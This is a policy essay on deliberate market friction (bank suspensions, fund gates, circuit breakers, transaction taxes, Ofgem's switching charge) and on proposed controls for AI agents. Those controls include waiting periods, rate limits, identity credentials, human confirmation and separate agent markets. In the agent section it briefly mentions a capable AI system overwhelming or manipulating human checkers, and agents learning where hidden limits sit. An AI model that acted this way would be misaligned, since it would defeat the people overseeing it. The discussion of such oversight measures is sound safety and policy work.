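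An American saver can also get around the banks' restrictions by opening an account at a new bank and having it collect the money from the old one, using the old account's number. The old bank may limit or delay a large transfer, but it can't stop one by refusing to let Muse log in. A small bank that wants deposits could therefore accept agents that JPMorgan turns away, as long as the saver passes the identity checks in person.

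In the British energy market, the new supplier already arranges the switch, and the old one can object only on limited grounds. Agents could therefore change markets like this one sooner than markets where the current provider controls cancellation. Agents may take longest to affect gyms that accept cancellations only by post, unless the agents can also send letters.

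## Friction added on purpose in markets, and how it worked

If AI agents remove friction that used to come from people's limited time, regulators can put some back. For decades they have added friction to financial and energy markets through limits on withdrawals, trading halts, tiny delays, taxes and charges for taking a rival's customers. The results have varied widely. A bank closure ended a national panic, but regulators abandoned one trading halt within four days.

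### Closing the counter during a run

A bank can end a run by suspending withdrawals. In Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, a credible promise to do so is enough to prevent a pure panic. The bank in the earlier example has $20 in cash, $80 in good loans and $90 in deposits. If it announces that it will pay out its $20 and then suspend withdrawals until its borrowers repay, it never has to sell a loan at a loss, and the $80 covers the $70 it still owes. Depositors who don't need cash today lose nothing by waiting, whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run.

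This fails if people need $30 that day for wages and rent, because some of them won't get it. It also fails if the loans are bad. If the loans will repay only $60, the depositors who wait lose $10 in total, and anyone who suspects this will try to get part of the first $20.

Suspending bank withdrawals both failed and succeeded in the United States in 1933. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks. Depositors elsewhere feared the same and withdrew their money, which led other governors to close or restrict their banks too. On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. Over the next week Congress passed an emergency banking law, and officials began reopening the banks they judged sound, with the Federal Reserve ready to supply them with currency. William Silber (2009) found that by the end of March people had returned about two-thirds of their hoarded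 cash to the banks.

### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund collects cash from investors, lends it for short periods, and lets the investors withdraw on any business day. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies, and these loans are hard to sell in a crisis. Investors ran on prime funds in 2008, and the funds' regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), responded with *Money Market Fund Reform; Amendments to Form PF* (2014), which gave the funds new ways to slow withdrawals. From 2016, a prime fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a gate) or charge departing investors up to 2% once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Weekly liquid assets are cash and whatever would turn into cash within a week.

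Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule, and one of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave before a gate closed. A few weeks later, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014) set out the reasoning in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They considered well-informed investors who hear that a fund's loans have become riskier but must wait to learn whether they have gone bad.

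Suppose such an investor has $100 in the fund and there is a 10% chance that the loans are bad. If the loans are good, waiting pays $105. Without a gate, the investor can still withdraw $100 after learning that the loans are bad, so waiting is worth $104.50 on average and the investor stays. With a gate, the fund blocks withdrawals if the loans turn out bad, and the investor gets back, say, $50. Waiting is then worth only $99.50 on average, less than the $100 available now, so the investor leaves immediately. The gate causes this withdrawal even though there is a 90% chance that the loans are good.

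In *"Preemptive Runs" and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*, the fund industry's trade body, ICI, called the theory interesting but doubted that it would hold in practice.

Gates were tested in March 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading and investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds in two weeks, about 30% of the funds' assets (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). Each fund had to publish daily the share of its assets that counted as weekly liquid assets. A fund that starts at 40% and pays departing investors out of these assets reaches 30%, the threshold for a possible gate, after losing about 14% of its money. Investors could therefore see a fund nearing that threshold within days.

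Investors withdrew fastest from the funds closest to imposing a gate. During the crisis, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was strongest among funds whose weekly liquid assets were already below 40%. Li and colleagues found that daily liquid assets, the share that would turn into cash overnight, made no difference to withdrawals. That share had no connection to gates, but investors should have cared about it at least as much if they were simply avoiding funds that were short of cash.

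In 2008, before gates existed, withdrawals did not speed up near the 30% line either. But institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their assets in that run too. So the evidence that investors singled out the funds nearest a gate is stronger than the evidence that gates made the whole run bigger.

No fund blocked withdrawals or charged a fee in March 2020, and only one let its liquid assets fall below 30%. But the threat of these restrictions also changed how fund managers behaved. According to the SEC, managers had an incentive to stay above 30% by selling longer-term loans in a nearly frozen market, instead of paying investors from the liquid assets they held for such a crisis. The run stopped after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so they could buy the funds' assets.

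In July 2023, the SEC (2023) removed the gates and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets. This fee has a threshold too, but nobody knows a day's total withdrawals until the orders are in. The investors who leave that day bear the cost. A fund can still suspend withdrawals if it is closing permanently.

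### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges use a similar device, the circuit breaker, which stops trading after prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell almost 23% in one day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

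The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. The figures in the table come from *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by American exchanges with advice from trading firms.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
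| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but trading became more orderly. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and the second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon subsided. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker, which took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On the first day, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), prices reached the first trigger at about 1:13 p.m. and plunged again as soon as trading resumed, and the market closed early. On Thursday it closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening and, according to Fortune's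 *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said its negative effect had outweighed its positive one.

Traders call the suspected problem the magnet effect. Suppose a trader has to raise $1 million today and would lose $30,000 if the market closed first. If the chance of closure is 5%, waiting costs $1,500 on average, so selling now is worth a price cut of up to 0.15%. If the chance is 50%, selling now is worth a cut of up to 1.5%. Each hurried sale pushes the market closer to the trigger, which gives the next trader more reason to hurry.

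China's triggers were two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after the first halt, traders knew that another small fall would close the market. The United States had made nearly the same mistake. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow was down about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the index was down 7.2% and the second trigger had closed the market for the day. American exchanges then moved the triggers much further apart.

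But Chinese traders had other reasons to sell. After the crash of 2015, regulators had banned large shareholders from selling for six months, and the ban was due to expire that Friday. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. The ban therefore gave people a reason to sell before Friday, just as the circuit breaker gave them a reason to sell before prices fell far enough to halt trading. After the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, the Shanghai index fell roughly another 12% by the end of the month, so the halts were clearly not the only cause of the slump.

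Researchers still disagree about whether the American triggers pull prices toward them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which investors dislike being stuck with shares while the market is closed, so prices swing more as a halt approaches. The paper reports this pattern in S&P 500 futures trading between 2013 and 2020. But the market comes close to a halt on the days with the most alarming news, which makes the effect of the halt itself hard to isolate.

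The Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% but turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March it came within a point of the second trigger. But two near misses are weak evidence, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. *Circuit breakers and market quality* offers better evidence. It examined detailed trading records from March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed results. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but people also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

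A 15-minute halt seems to do little harm if prices rarely reach its trigger and the market will reopen soon, but it may also do little good. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen says the market had shown no obvious signs of malfunction before the March 2020 halts and would probably have been fine without them. Chen recommends wider triggers in volatile markets, such as China's, and halts that respond to signs of disorder as well as to price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in a model, that a halt triggered by volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a price level.

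### Delays too short for a person to notice

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending it through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay protects customers whose orders follow the market price automatically. Suppose somebody has an order on IEX to sell at the market price, which rises from $10.00 to $10.02 on other exchanges. Without the delay, a very fast trader could see the change first and buy on IEX at $10.00. With it, the trader's order is still in the cable when IEX updates the sell order to $10.02.

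IEX became a full exchange in 2016, and Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, found no sign that this had damaged the wider market. But IEX handles only a few per cent of American share trading. A rival, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later after failing to attract much more business.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough remedy in "The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (2015). They studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one moved, the other briefly lagged, and whoever reacted first could make a nearly certain profit. Traders spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a new cable between the two cities. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

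They suggested replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Being first within the interval would bring no advantage. If one trader is faster than another by δ and auctions take place every τ, the extra speed matters only when news arrives in the last moments before an auction, which is a share

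δ/τ

of the time. With a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, the share is one in a thousand. In the rest of the cases, both traders see the news in time and have to compete by offering a better price.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) examined message records from the London Stock Exchange and found that races between fast traders made up about a fifth of trading in the largest shares. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. But exchanges that sell fast connections have little reason to make speed worthless. Taiwan's stock exchange had used batch auctions for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

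These delays have no trigger, so nobody can rush to trade before they take effect. They are also far too short to help in a panic, since a bank that needs a day to answer a false rumour gains nothing from a 350-microsecond delay.

### Sand in the wheels

In the 1970s the economist James Tobin proposed a tax of about 1% on every exchange of one currency for another, to "throw some sand in the wheels" of international money markets. He thought money moved between countries so easily that governments could no longer set interest rates to suit their own economies.

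Tobin's tax would fall most heavily on short-term investments. An investor who moves money abroad and back pays 1% twice. If foreign bonds pay two percentage points more a year, a one-week investment earns an extra 0.04% but costs 2% in tax. A one-year investment breaks even, and over ten years the tax comes to only 0.2% a year. In principle, it would discourage speculators and barely affect long-term investors. Tobin recognised that traders would move to wherever there was no tax unless countries adopted it together, which they never did.

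When Sweden taxed share trades on its own, much of the trading moved abroad. The tax began in 1984 at 0.5% for the buyer and 0.5% for the seller, and Sweden doubled both rates in 1986. It applied only to trades through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid it by using a broker in London. Steven Umlauf (1993) found that about 60% of trading in the 11 most heavily traded Swedish shares moved there after the increase. Share prices in Sweden did not become steadier.

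Sweden added a tax on bond trading in 1989. The rate was at most 0.15%, yet bond trading fell by about 85% in the first week, and the tax raised only a small fraction of the expected revenue. It had abolished both taxes by the end of 1991.

Britain has charged a similar tax on shares for much longer without driving the trading abroad. Buyers of shares in British companies pay 0.5% wherever they trade, because the tax applies to the transfer of ownership, not to the broker. Some investors still avoid it, mainly through contracts that track a share's price without transferring the share.

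### Making suppliers pay for customers they win

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, added friction to switching by charging suppliers rather than customers. After the supplier failures of 2021, it feared that a sharp fall in wholesale prices would cause more failures, because suppliers that had bought energy in advance would lose customers to cheaper rivals. In April 2022 it introduced the market stabilisation charge, which required a supplier that gained a household to pay the supplier that lost it.

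Ofgem (2022) first set the trigger at a wholesale price 30% below the one built into the price cap on default tariffs, and the charge covered 75% of the losses beyond that point. Before it had ever applied, Ofgem's *Decision on changes to market stabilisation charge* (2022) reduced the trigger to 10% and raised the share covered to 85%. In simplified form, for each unit of energy,

charge = share covered × (trigger price − current wholesale price)

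and there is no charge while the wholesale price is above the trigger price.

Suppose the cap is based on a wholesale cost of £600 for a household's energy, and the household's supplier has bought the energy at that price. The trigger price is £540. The table shows what happens if the household switches supplier, assuming the new supplier adds the whole charge to the household's bill.

| Wholesale price now | Charge | Household's saving without the charge | Household's saving with it |
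|---|---|---|---|
| £540 | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| £480 | £51 | £120 | £69 |
| £400 | £119 | £200 | £81 |

With wholesale prices at £400, the £119 charge cuts the old supplier's loss from £200 to £81 when the household leaves. Under the original settings, the charge would have been £15. Once prices are below the trigger, the household gains only 15p from each further £1 fall.

The charge first took effect on 16 November 2022, according to Utility Week's *Market Stabilisation Charge triggered for the first time*. Ofgem let the rule lapse in March 2024. After conflict in the Middle East pushed up wholesale prices in 2026, Ofgem brought the rule back in dormant form so that it can activate the charge quickly after a consultation.

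In its *Decision on Market Stabilisation Charge licence condition* (2026), Ofgem believes that the charge, when first used, gave suppliers more reason to buy energy in advance and reduced the risk that all customers would have to pay for further supplier failures. It accepts that the charge made fixed tariffs slightly more expensive. Switching fell sharply in 2022, but Ofgem does not blame the charge, which did not apply for most of that year. Few people had reason to switch because the price cap was cheaper than the fixed deals on offer. The share of customers on fixed tariffs has since returned to about its pre-crisis level.

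This shows that the charge didn't cause switching to collapse, but it doesn't show that the charge saved any supplier. By the time the charge applied, the government had also begun subsidising household energy, and new rules have since required suppliers to hold more capital. One supplier argued that companies expecting compensation would take less care to build up their own reserves. Ofgem replied that its capital rules prevent this, and that partly insuring suppliers against losses on energy bought in advance encourages them to buy ahead.

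Price comparison websites, which earn money when people switch, objected that the charge punished customers for doing what the government wanted. They also argued that it would deter investors from backing new suppliers, since growing companies would pay the charge more often than they received it. Ofgem answered that people who switch in a falling market keep the savings, while everybody shares the cost if their old supplier fails. It also preferred the charge to raising the price cap afterwards, which would have put the cost on customers who had not switched.

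### What separated success from failure

A trigger that people can see coming does the most harm when crossing it suddenly makes them worse off. Investors in a prime fund could withdraw everything when its weekly liquid assets stood at 31%, and perhaps nothing at 29%. The energy charge was just as easy to foresee, but it rose gradually from zero. When the wholesale price in the example falls from £541 to £539, the charge is only 85p, so customers gain little by rushing to switch beforehand.

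The effect of a threshold also depends on how many investors monitor it. Retail investors in prime funds faced the same possible gates as institutions in March 2020, but they began withdrawing a week later, and their funds lost about 11% of their assets, compared with 30% at institutional funds. Retail investors probably had other reasons to be calmer, but few households check a fund's liquid assets every day. AI agents could easily do so, and a threshold that was harmless when customers were inattentive might then cause a rush.

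Friction in one market also works badly if people can trade in another. The American halts cover every stock exchange and the options markets, and the Chicago futures exchange stops trading too. In March 2020, the futures exchange stopped trading manually, about a minute after each halt began, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps. A one-minute gap could matter more with faster software.

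A pause should also last about as long as the repair it is meant to allow. IEX needs less than 350 microseconds to update a price. MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* points out that a 15-minute halt gives the clearing houses that guarantee trades time to check whether their members can pay and to demand more collateral. In 1933 the government needed a week to start reopening sound banks. A ten-day gate on withdrawals would have helped a prime fund little, because its managers could not revive the market for its loans.

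Who bears the burden of a friction affects behaviour as well as fairness. A gate restricts the investors still in the fund when it takes effect, so it rewards leaving early. A fee on departing investors encourages them to stay, unless they can avoid it by leaving a day sooner. Some frictions shift costs onto people who never agreed to them. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that some traders' orders could skip. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf (2017) found that those traders gained, while trading conditions in the rest of the market got worse.

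One alternative to gates would need no trigger. Patrick McCabe and colleagues (2013) proposed that a money market fund always hold back a small share of each investor's recent balance for a time after a withdrawal. If the share were 5%, an investor with $1 million could take out $950,000 immediately but would have to wait for the other $50,000, which would remain exposed to the fund's losses. In one version, the money held back from people who leave during a crisis would absorb losses first, so running could cost them money. The disadvantage is that the restriction would apply every day, even in calm years, and many investors might move to funds without it.

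## Adding friction to AI agents as a safety measure

Regulators and platforms could slow down AI agents without slowing down people who act for themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes limits, charges and emergency stops for markets in which agents deal with one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) describes systems that would tie agents to their owners and let people intervene and undo mistakes. Each measure works against some problems but does almost nothing about others.

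### Waiting periods and rate limits

A waiting period holds an agent's transfer for a fixed time, during which the owner or the bank can cancel it. Banks already hold some transfers to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A year later, major banks in Singapore began to reject online transfers, or hold them for 24 hours, if more than half the balance of an account with S$50,000 or more would be withdrawn within a day.

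These rules apply whether a person or an agent makes the transfer. A wait that applied only to agents would be easy to avoid, because the owner could log in and send the money by hand. This might take only a minute if the agent had already filled in the details and sent an alert. European law has instead moved toward faster transfers, and since October 2025 it has required banks in the euro area to offer euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour.

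Chan and colleagues suggest making some actions reversible, so that a bank could carry out a transfer immediately and undo it if the agent had malfunctioned. This spares most customers the wait, but the recipient cannot safely spend the money until the transfer can no longer be reversed. Reversibility could also make the agents' owners careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging them a premium or making them bear part of the loss.

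A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. It would stop one person's agent from sending 500 job applications overnight, but not a bank run in which 100,000 agents each make a single transfer.

For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose a limit on the whole market that tightens in stages. If software detected a sudden surge in transactions, it would first slow down the fastest agents or charge them more. In an emergency, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone found the cause. They also want to hide the monitoring details from the agents, which might avoid the rush that a visible threshold caused in money market funds. But a secret limit would be hard to challenge, and agents could learn roughly where it was from repeated halts.

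### Small charges per action

Tomašev and colleagues propose small taxes on dealings between agents, and fees that reflect the harm an action does. Suppose an agent would otherwise send 5,000 messages to haggle £20 off a hotel bill. With a tax of a penny a message, this would cost £50, so the agent would stop much sooner. An agent that sent 20 messages would pay only 20p. Under the harm-based fees, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay more if 95% of it repeated what was already there, because clutter makes the database worse for everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar charge already in use on the web, where the network company Cloudflare lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages.

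A charge deters only actions that are worth less than the charge. A one-cent charge will not stop anyone from moving $1 million out of a bank they think is failing.

Fees charged by public bodies can deter the wrong people. In 2013, Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a claim to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. It noted that the share of successful claims had not risen, though it should have if the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases.

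A refundable deposit would be fairer. If a tribunal took £20 and returned it unless the claim proved baseless, someone with a 95% chance of a refund would pay £1 on average, and someone with a 20% chance would pay £16. But even a refundable £20 is an obstacle for someone who does not have it that week. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar bond for AI agents that take on high-stakes tasks. An agent would lose its bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, so how well the bond works depends on the overseer's judgement.

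### Proving whose agent it is

Rate limits fail if one person can run a thousand agents under different names. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tying each agent's ID to the verified identity of a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only in specified circumstances, such as a court case.

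With such a system, a bank could estimate how much of its money AI agents control. But thieves could steal IDs, and a leak could expose whistleblowers or others who need to stay anonymous. Certificates that vouch for an agent's safety could also mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that websites certified by one company for their privacy practices were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

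Another approach is a credential showing that an agent belongs to a unique person, without naming that person. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that rely on iris scans or on a network of people who vouch for each other. An office could then allow each person a few free applications, although people could still lend or sell their credentials.

None of these measures works if an agent can pass for its owner in an ordinary browser. Chan and colleagues propose giving agents a separate interface to a website, with faster service and higher limits to encourage them to use it. In an emergency, a bank could then shut off the agents' interface while people kept using the ordinary site. In January 2025 they warned that this might be urgent, because agents still struggled with websites built for people but might soon manage them. Muse now operates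 such websites with its owner's stored passwords, so the separate interface has lost much of its appeal.

### Asking the owner first

Human confirmation has the most official support of these measures. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. In November 2026, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve called for checks that the customer has explicitly agreed to each action and for technical limits on what agents can do, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (信報財經新聞).

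A problem with permission requests is that people get used to approving them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that people had stopped reading them. But Anthropic also found that new users had all requests approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users did interrupt the agent more often, so some had switched from checking each step to watching for trouble.

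Other warnings show how much design matters. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) examined 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than about a quarter of warnings about malicious software or fake websites.

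One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful. An owner who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and soon stops reading the requests. Now suppose a filter shows the owner only ten of every 1,000 requests, but catches 90% of the harmful ones. About one in eleven of the requests shown should then be refused, which gives the owner a good reason to read them all. But the owner never sees the 10% of harmful requests that the filter misses.

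Requiring confirmation helps prevent mistakes and fraud, but it would do much less to prevent a bank run, because someone who receives the message "Your bank may be failing. Move $600,000 now?" will probably tap yes.

### Keeping agents in a market of their own

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues consider partly separating agents' dealings from the rest of the economy. Agents might have their own currency. If two people's agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could give way in exchange for some of it and spend that later on something its owner cared about more. Limits on converting the currency into ordinary money would contain a crash. If ten million people could each convert up to £100 a day, a fault in the agents' market could move at most £1 billion a day into or out of the wider economy.

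*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes barriers inside the agents' market. For example, an agent in a section for running code could reach private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. The paper also proposes human checks on actions that affect the outside world, but warns that a capable system might overwhelm the checkers with requests or manipulate them.

Separation is difficult because people want agents to affect the outside world. It could work for haggling over bookings or computing time, where most of the activity can stay inside the separated environment. It cannot make savings transfers safer, because an agent must be able to move real money to do the task.

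### A day's notice for large withdrawals

A notice period is the measure aimed most directly at bank runs. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits, half of it from 5,000 firms with $1 million each, of which deposit insurance covers $250,000 per firm. The bank has $1 billion in cash and could borrow another $4 billion against its loans, but that would take half a day to arrange. Under a new rule, customers with more than the insured amount can withdraw up to $100,000 a day without notice, but must give 24 hours' notice to withdraw more. The rule applies to both people and agents, so a firm can't avoid it by logging in by hand.

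A false rumour starts at 9 a.m., and within ten minutes all 5,000 firms ask for all their money. Without the rule, the bank runs out of cash in two minutes. With it, the bank pays out $500 million that morning and has a day to answer the rumour and arrange the loan. Even if nobody changes their mind, the bank can pay the remaining $4.5 billion the next day.

Whether a notice period works depends on its details. If firms could withdraw $250,000 each without notice, they would take out $1.25 billion that morning and the bank would fail. If customers could see that $4.5 billion was under notice, the figure might frighten others. An agent could also give notice every day and cancel it the next, so that its owner could always withdraw. The bank could prevent this by paying no interest on money under notice. At 4%, one cancelled notice on $900,000 would cost a firm $99 in interest, but doing it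 every day would cost $36,000 a year. On accounts that pay no interest, the bank would have to charge a fee instead.

Now suppose the rumour is true, and the bank's assets are worth only $9 billion. Without the rule, the 1,000 fastest firms take all the cash and lose nothing. Once the regulator closes the bank, the other 4,000 lose about $83,000 each, because uninsured depositors share the shortfall proportionally with the insurance fund. With the rule, all 5,000 firms lose about $68,000 each if the regulator closes the bank before the notice periods end. That is fairer to slow firms, but it removes much of the reward for watching a bank closely, so the bank's managers would face less pressure from alert depositors. If the regulator did nothing that day, the rule would only delay the run.

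The rule would also affect deposits in normal times. Suppose a firm sees a 1% chance each year that the wait will make it miss a payment, at a cost of $50,000. That is an expected loss of $500 a year. If the bank has a 0.3% chance of failing and the firm's agent would otherwise have withdrawn the money in time, the risk of being trapped adds about $200. To keep the firm, the bank would have to pay it an extra $700 a year, or 0.08% of the money that requires notice. Across all 5,000 firms, the bank would pay an extra $3.5 million a year.

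Some firms would probably prefer to spread their money over four banks so that all of it is insured. If half of them did, the bank would have to replace about $1.9 billion of deposits. It would then be less vulnerable to a run but have less cheap funding.

Some bank accounts already have notice periods. American banks must reserve the right to demand at least seven days' notice for withdrawals from savings accounts, though they almost never use it. A bank that invoked this right only in a crisis would signal that it was in trouble. British banks offer accounts that always require notice, usually in exchange for a better interest rate, so customers know the terms before they deposit money.

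### The people who wait longest

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls friction "sludge" when it keeps people from things they want or are entitled to. In "Sludge and Ordeals" (2019), he noted that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015, about 30 hours per person. He accepted that sludge can prevent fraud, protect privacy, discourage reckless decisions and direct help to those who need it most, but concluded that these justifications are usually more convincing in principle than in practice.

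Friction aimed at agents could also become sludge. A capable agent would avoid some of the delay by knowing every exemption, giving notice in time and spreading deposits across banks, while someone with a less capable agent, or none, would face all of it. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable assistants already negotiate better deals for their users. A ban on agents would be even worse for a disabled applicant who relies on one to complete a benefits form.

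The effect of added friction depends on who encounters it. More than 99% of American deposit accounts are below the insurance limit, so the notice rule would affect few households. A monthly allowance of free applications would also leave most people unaffected. But a puzzle that every benefits applicant must solve to prove they are human would be hardest for people with poor eyesight. Sunstein recommends that organisations audit their sludge by measuring how much time it takes. An office that wants to slow agents down could also measure this, and check which applicants give up.

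### When money can go elsewhere

A bank that introduced the notice rule alone might lose its large depositors to banks without it. *Virtual Agent Economies* similarly argues that no single participant can decide how separate agents' markets are, because that depends on everyone's choices. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that have them may lose business to agents that don't. It suggests certifying safe agents so that they can charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificate.

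A rule for all banks would not be enough, since money can also leave the banking system. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that US regulators are considering how to treat rewards on stablecoins, while community banks are challenging crypto firms' applications for bank charters. An agent that had to wait a day at every bank would have a reason to keep its owner's cash in stablecoins.

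This has already happened in the United States, where regulators for decades capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, partly to keep them from competing too hard. When market rates rose far above the caps in the late 1970s, savers moved to money market funds, which had no cap. The funds grew from less than $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982, and Congress began phasing out the caps in 1980.

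Deliberate friction therefore has to cover close substitutes or be small enough that few people bother to avoid it. The 0.08% in the notice example might be small enough, but a week's notice probably would not be.

Banks could also use safety as an excuse to keep customers, since agents threaten their profits as well as their stability. A rule can remove much of this temptation by applying equally to the bank's own agent, so that a transfer to a rival waits no longer than one to the bank's own investment fund. It could also require the bank to pay the rival's interest rate for each day it holds the money, unless the customer cancels the transfer. On $900,000 moving from 1% to 4%, that would cost the bank an extra $74 a day. A bank could afford this when it had a real concern about fraud, but would gain nothing by delaying everybody for months.

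### Repairing what friction was hiding

Instead of slowing depositors, governments could make fast withdrawals safer. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in *The End of Alchemy* (2016) that banks pledge enough assets to the central bank in advance to cover everything that depositors and other lenders could withdraw at short notice. The bank in the notice example needed half a day to borrow $4 billion. If it had already pledged $5 billion of loans, and the central bank lent 80 cents for each dollar of loans, it could borrow the $4 billion immediately, provided the central bank was open. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had pledged little collateral for emergency borrowing and could not add more in time.

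Congress could also raise the insurance limit for business accounts to $1 million, so that none of the 5,000 firms would have a reason to join a run. In 2023, the FDIC examined several ways to extend insurance and favoured higher limits for accounts that businesses use for payments. The bank could also raise more capital, which would help in some situations where the other measures would not.

| Measure | False rumour | Real losses | Savers leaving for better rates |
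|---|---|---|---|
| A day's notice | Gives the bank a day to respond | Spreads losses more evenly | Delays them by a day |
| Central bank loans at any hour | Pay everyone who leaves | May keep a bad bank open | Replace cheap deposits with dearer funding |
| Insurance up to $1 million | Removes the reason to leave | Moves losses to the insurance fund | Does nothing |
| More capital | Makes the rumour less believable | Absorbs them | Gives the bank time to adjust |

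Other systems need different repairs. In the earlier health insurance example, 60 healthy workers stayed in a $5,400 plan that was worth only $3,500 to them, which helped pay for their 40 sick colleagues. Their employer could take $2,000 from everyone's pay to cut the premium to $3,400. Healthy workers would then stay by choice, because the premium would be less than the plan was worth to them. They would still pay $5,400 in total, but the subsidy would be visible and would no longer depend on their inattention.

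A public office can hire more staff to keep up with its caseload. The tribunal that could decide 1,000 cases a month but received 1,176 would need about 18% more capacity to stop its backlog growing. It would need to decide another 350 cases a month to clear, within a year, the 4,200 that had built up over the previous two. If each decision costs £1,000, the extra work would cost about £6.3 million in that year and £2.1 million a year afterwards.

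### Speed, cost and cleverer agents

Friction is usually faster to introduce than repairs. A regulator might bring in a notice rule within months, whereas governments agreed the Basel III capital standards in 2010 and took until 2019 to phase in the main requirements. But repairs can be fast in an emergency. In March 2023, American authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature two days after the first closed. The FDIC later charged other banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

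Friction also looks cheaper than capital. In the example, a day's notice costs the bank $3.5 million a year. Raising $500 million of new capital instead would cost an extra $25 million a year if capital cost five percentage points more than deposits. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that figures like this overstate the cost to society. A bank with more capital is less risky, so its investors should accept lower returns, and part of the bank's extra cost comes from losing a tax advantage or an implicit government guarantee that somebody else was paying for. The comparison also ignores capital's ability to absorb losses, which a day's notice doesn't have.

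Repairs are not always fairer. Higher insurance limits, for example, would mainly help firms with large balances, and banks might recover the premiums from ordinary customers. But these costs would at least be visible, unlike those paid by customers who forget to switch.

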